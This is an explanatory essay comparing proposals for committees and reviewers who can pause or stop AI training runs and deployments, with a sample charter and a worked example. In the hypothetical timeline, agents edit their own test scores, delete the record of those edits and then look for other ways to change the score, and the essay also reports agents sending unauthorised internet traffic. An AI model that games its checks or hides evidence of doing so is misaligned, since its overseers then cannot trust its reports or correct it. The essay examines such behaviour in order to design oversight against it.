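*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving committees, rather than individual researchers, a veto over the transfer or deployment of AI research for harmful uses, especially military ones. Its sample university committee has three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. The community representatives would give groups that the technology might harm a vote as well as a chance to comment. Researchers could still investigate and publish freely, although one sample rule, for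 research grants, requires a committee's review before publication.

Sahoo and colleagues support their case with a small mathematical model. If n people share responsibility for a decision, and each additional person coordinates with the others with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

αⁿ⁻¹/n.

With six people and α = 0.95, that comes to about 13%. Sahoo and colleagues set it to 100% for a team with a veto. The model illustrates how shared responsibility can fade, but it isn't evidence that a veto would work.

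| Proposal | Who can stop work | What they can stop | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A supervisor inside the company | Large training runs, releases, agents outside a sandbox | An independent outside body |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Any member of staff | A training run | The project's board |
| Stix and colleagues | An independent board | Internal use of a model | The same board |
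| Sahoo and colleagues | A mixed committee | Military and other harmful uses | An appeals board |

### How a stop would end

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the person who halted a run would have to justify it in writing, perhaps within the hour. If the project's compliance and risk teams found the threat credible, the board and a senior government official would hear about it within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and researchers would have to convince the board that the run was safe before resuming it. The last two rules conflict if nobody senior answers in time, because the pause would end without approval but the run could not resume until the board was convinced. A company that copied the plan should specify that the run stays stopped in that case.

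Voting rules can also decide who wins a close dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority of the board to approve each major step: starting pretraining, moving on to later training, using the model internally and giving it new permissions. If the threshold were two thirds, three objectors on an eight-member board could block a step. Sahoo and colleagues' sample committee has eight members but needs five votes to veto a use, so four objectors would fail. The committee has 30 days to decide, and Sahoo and colleagues don't specify whether the technology's transfer to a company must wait for the vote. If it doesn't have to wait, the company could have the technology before the committee votes.

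Rosenbacke and colleagues would send an unresolved dispute to a named senior person in the company, then to its board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Only that body could extend an emergency stop. But they describe it as five to seven people who would read companies' answers about who controls what and would not evaluate models. Such a group would struggle to judge whether a strange test result justified another week's delay. It would need technical staff or a panel of experts it could call at short notice.

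### Who would get the job

A company might hire a fierce critic as an adviser but prefer someone more agreeable if the job came with a veto. Suppose the critic would notice 80% of serious dangers and persuade executives to act on half of her warnings. The agreeable reviewer would notice only 30% but could stop the work whenever he noticed one. The critic would prevent 40% of the dangers and the veto holder 30%, so the company would be safer with the adviser.

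This objection is strong if the company alone chooses the veto holder. Boeing can't appoint its own certifiers without the FAA's approval, and an AI company could similarly need an outside body's consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the companies pay into a common fund, from which the outside body would pay the reviewers. Their outline limits each contributor to 20% of the body's money, so it would need at least five contributors. They also want reviewers to serve fixed terms and wait before taking a job at the company they supervised. They admit that reviewers would still depend on the company for access, and that many of the people qualified for the job have worked or will work at an AI company.

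Stix and colleagues would let the company appoint the outside experts on its board, which leaves the board largely dependent on the company. They acknowledge that a company might disband or overrule the board, and cite what happened to OpenAI's directors after they dismissed Altman. They also suggest filling the board with government officials once models become a national security concern. A company would find officials harder to dismiss, but a government might review a model leniently if it wanted the model for its own military.

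### What companies' frameworks provide

Most AI companies' published rules fall well short of these designs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' rules for each governance criterion would score 75% on governance.

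| What the framework provides | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, Nvidia) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 90% (G42) |
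| Governance as a whole | 49% | 35% | 49% (Anthropic) |

These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised. They also don't measure a veto directly. OpenAI scored well for a board that can reverse decisions, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the company's leaders may also make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. That group isn't independent of management, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* describes it as a group of OpenAI leaders.

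Some of the scores are already out of date. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings, but Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers it selects. But in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining that change at length, which other companies hadn't done when they weakened their frameworks. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August.

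### A one-page charter

A company could combine the stronger parts of these proposals in a charter of about one page. It might read:

1. Reviewers must agree in writing before any large training run, first internal use of a model, new permission for an AI agent, or test or release involving outside users. Linked runs count as one, and the rule applies to every department.
2. Five working days before the work starts, the research lead submits the plan, data sources, test results, known incidents and a signed explanation of why the work is safe. Reviewers may read logs and test the model at any time.
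3. Any employee may pause work for one hour. A reviewer may then hold it for 24 hours if she can point to one worrying fact that others can check. The head reviewer may extend the hold to 72 hours.
4. Before the hold ends, a majority of the reviewers may turn it into a stop. They must find that the risk of serious harm exceeds an agreed level, or that the researchers haven't provided enough evidence to tell. They list what would end the stop, reconsider it every 14 days and keep it in force until they lift it.
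5. Only the board's safety committee may override a refusal, hold or stop, after hearing both sides. Members who vote to override sign a page that quotes the reviewers' objection, answers it and sets an expiry date. The outside body receives the page within a day, and the public receives a version without technical secrets within 90 days.
6. The company pays a fixed sum into a fund, and the outside body pays the reviewers from it. Bonuses don't depend on releases or on the number of stops. Senior reviewers from other teams decide promotions.
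7. The outside body approves each reviewer, and only it may dismiss one. Reviewers serve three years, move to a different research team after 18 months, and wait a year after leaving before they join a team they reviewed.
8. Reviewers control 3% of the company's current computing power each quarter. The company extends a research team's deadline by the length of any hold or stop.
9. Every six months, the company publishes the number of submissions, changes after review, withdrawals, refusals, holds, stops, overrides, unapproved jobs and later incidents in approved work. It also publishes the median review time.
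10. The company gives six months' notice before changing these rules and needs the outside body's consent.

The hour-long pause comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, and the common fund, fixed terms and signed overrides come from Rosenbacke and colleagues. The numbers are guesses that a company would have to adjust. The most important choice is to require more evidence and more people's agreement for longer interruptions, since one odd log entry can justify losing a day but probably not a month.

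Moving reviewers after 18 months should make capture less likely, but the company would lose some of their knowledge of the project each time. It could limit the loss by moving only a third of the team every six months.

California law offers a modest way to enforce the charter. Stelling and colleagues explain that the state requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it's unclear what counts as one. A company that wrote the charter into its framework would risk a fine if it ignored a stop or abandoned the charter without notice. A $1 million fine might matter in a dispute over a few days of training, but it wouldn't deter a company from releasing a model worth billions.

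### One training run under the charter

Suppose a company wants to train a coding model for 30 days on 10,000 processors. The research lead submits the plan, along with test results from a smaller model. The reviewers approve the plan on condition that the model's agents have no internet access and that the team saves a copy of the model every hour. Training starts a week after the plan was submitted.

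| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | An engineer sees that agents have changed their own test scores in 14 of 2,000 tasks. She calls the duty officer, who saves the model and pauses the run. |
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | A reviewer checks the log and turns the pause into a 24-hour hold. The research lead suspects a bug. |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The researchers find a wrong setting that let agents edit the score file. In two tasks, however, the agents also deleted the record of the edit. |
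| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | The head reviewer extends the hold to Friday at 3 p.m. She asks the researchers to correct the setting and repeat the 2,000 tasks. |
| Thursday, 10 a.m. | The research lead asks the safety committee for an override because a rival plans to release a model next week. |
| Thursday, 4 p.m. | The committee hears both sides and refuses, since the repeat test will finish the next morning. |
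| Friday, 9 a.m. | In three tasks, the model looks for another way to change its score. A copy saved on Monday at 10 p.m. never does. |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | The reviewers let training restart from Monday's copy, with an alarm on the score file. |

To override the hold on Thursday, the committee members would have had to sign a page that mentioned the deleted records and explained why they didn't matter. That explanation would have been hard to write when waiting one night could give them a much better answer.

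The processors stop work on this run for 72 hours, and the team repeats 16 hours of training. If other approved jobs use 70% of the idle time, the company loses 216,000 processor-hours to the hold and 160,000 to the repeated training. At $2 per processor-hour, the total is $752,000, or about 5% of the run's $14.4 million cost. If a model that had learned to falsify its results would cost the company $50 million, the interruption is worthwhile when the risk of such a model is above 1.5%.

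If the wrong setting had explained everything, the reviewers would have lifted the hold on Wednesday morning, after 19 hours. The false stop would have cost about $114,000, less than 1% of the run's cost, and the company could afford several a year.

Researchers may lose patience with holds before the company runs out of money for them. Extending their deadline helps, because they don't have to work weekends to make up the lost days. The company also needs to keep a researcher free to answer reviewers' questions, much as Toyota needs team leaders who aren't covering a station. If most questions take an hour to settle, researchers will probably resent the occasional three-day hold less.

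### Whose job safety would be

The engineer noticed the changed scores because she was reading the log. If the lab had had a review team, she might have assumed the reviewers would read it. Suppose researchers catch 60% of dangerous faults on their own, and reviewers catch half of the rest, for a total of 80%. If the researchers then become less careful and catch only 20%, the total falls back to 60%, the same as before the company paid for a review team.

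The charter therefore requires the research lead to sign an explanation of why the work is safe. The reviewers' agreement means only that they found no reason to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want a named person to answer for every important decision, with a record of who challenged it. They would keep the challengers' names out of the public version of the record, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it.

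Requiring a signature can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They suggest judging people on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not on how the decision turned out. By that standard, a research lead would be faulted for leaving out the 14 changed scores, but not for reporting them and being wrong about why they changed.

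Reviewers could watch for a decline in the researchers' own checks by counting how many faults each group finds first. If the researchers' share keeps falling, the reviewers could send plans back for the team to check properly. That would delay the work but give researchers a reason to keep looking for faults themselves.

### If a rival keeps going

Stopping a training run does less good if a competitor trains a similar model the next month. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that stops on training and releases bind a company only once an agreed number of companies have signed the contract. This protects the first company to sign, but the veto might never take effect, because each company could wait for the others.

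Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American banks faced a similar problem before the country had a central bank. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed. Banks had a strong reason to stay in because they needed to do business with the other members. AI companies have no equivalent association, but Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that insurers, cloud providers and investors could refuse to deal with companies that rejected supervision. They expect that a law would eventually be needed to keep unwilling companies under supervision.

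Some existing frameworks make the rivalry worse. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Three companies could each allow themselves one percentage point more risk than the riskiest model already available. If that model carries a 5% risk, they could release models at 6%, 7% and 8% in turn without breaking their own rules.

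The objection applies mainly to dangers that a rival would create anyway. If a company's agents are about to break into a hospital's computers, stopping them prevents that break-in whatever other companies do. A company could therefore immediately adopt a veto over agents' permissions and internal use, even if it waited for other companies before accepting a veto over training.

Short holds also give rivals little time to get ahead. The hypothetical run above lost less than four days. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September despite a two-week pause, which Fortune described as the first time the company had paused development over safety. The charter would still let a committee override a stop because of a rival, but its members would have to put that reason in writing and sign it.

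### When research outpaces review

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which proposes auditors who report to a company's board, puts the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Sahoo and colleagues consider a review of 30 to 60 days modest because research projects last for years. At OpenAI's recent pace, a 60-day review would take up most of the time between releases.

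AI systems that do research could make the problem much worse. Suppose reviewers can handle ten submissions a week and researchers send them eight. If research doubles in speed, the reviewers receive 16 a week and fall behind by six. After ten weeks they have 60 unread submissions, or six weeks of work. Under the charter, those 60 projects wait instead of running unreviewed, so the research leaders have a reason to pay for more reviewers.

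Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it took to build each generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. They are more concerned about "review debt", their term for questions about one generation that are still unanswered when the company starts on the next. At OpenAI, engineers noticed unauthorised internet traffic from some of the company's agents in May 2026, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July. A team that needs two months to understand a warning can't safely approve a new model every ten weeks unless it can delay the next run.

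To avoid reading every plan, reviewers could approve a class of small experiments in advance, with limits on computing power and on what the agents may access, and have an AI system check that each experiment stays within them. But the checking model might share the blind spots of the model it checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues liken one model checking another to a single witness, whose word isn't enough. The reviewers would therefore need to examine a random sample of the experiments the system had approved. If they found dangerous ones, they could withdraw the advance approval until someone corrected the system, and the automated research would again have to wait for human reviewers.
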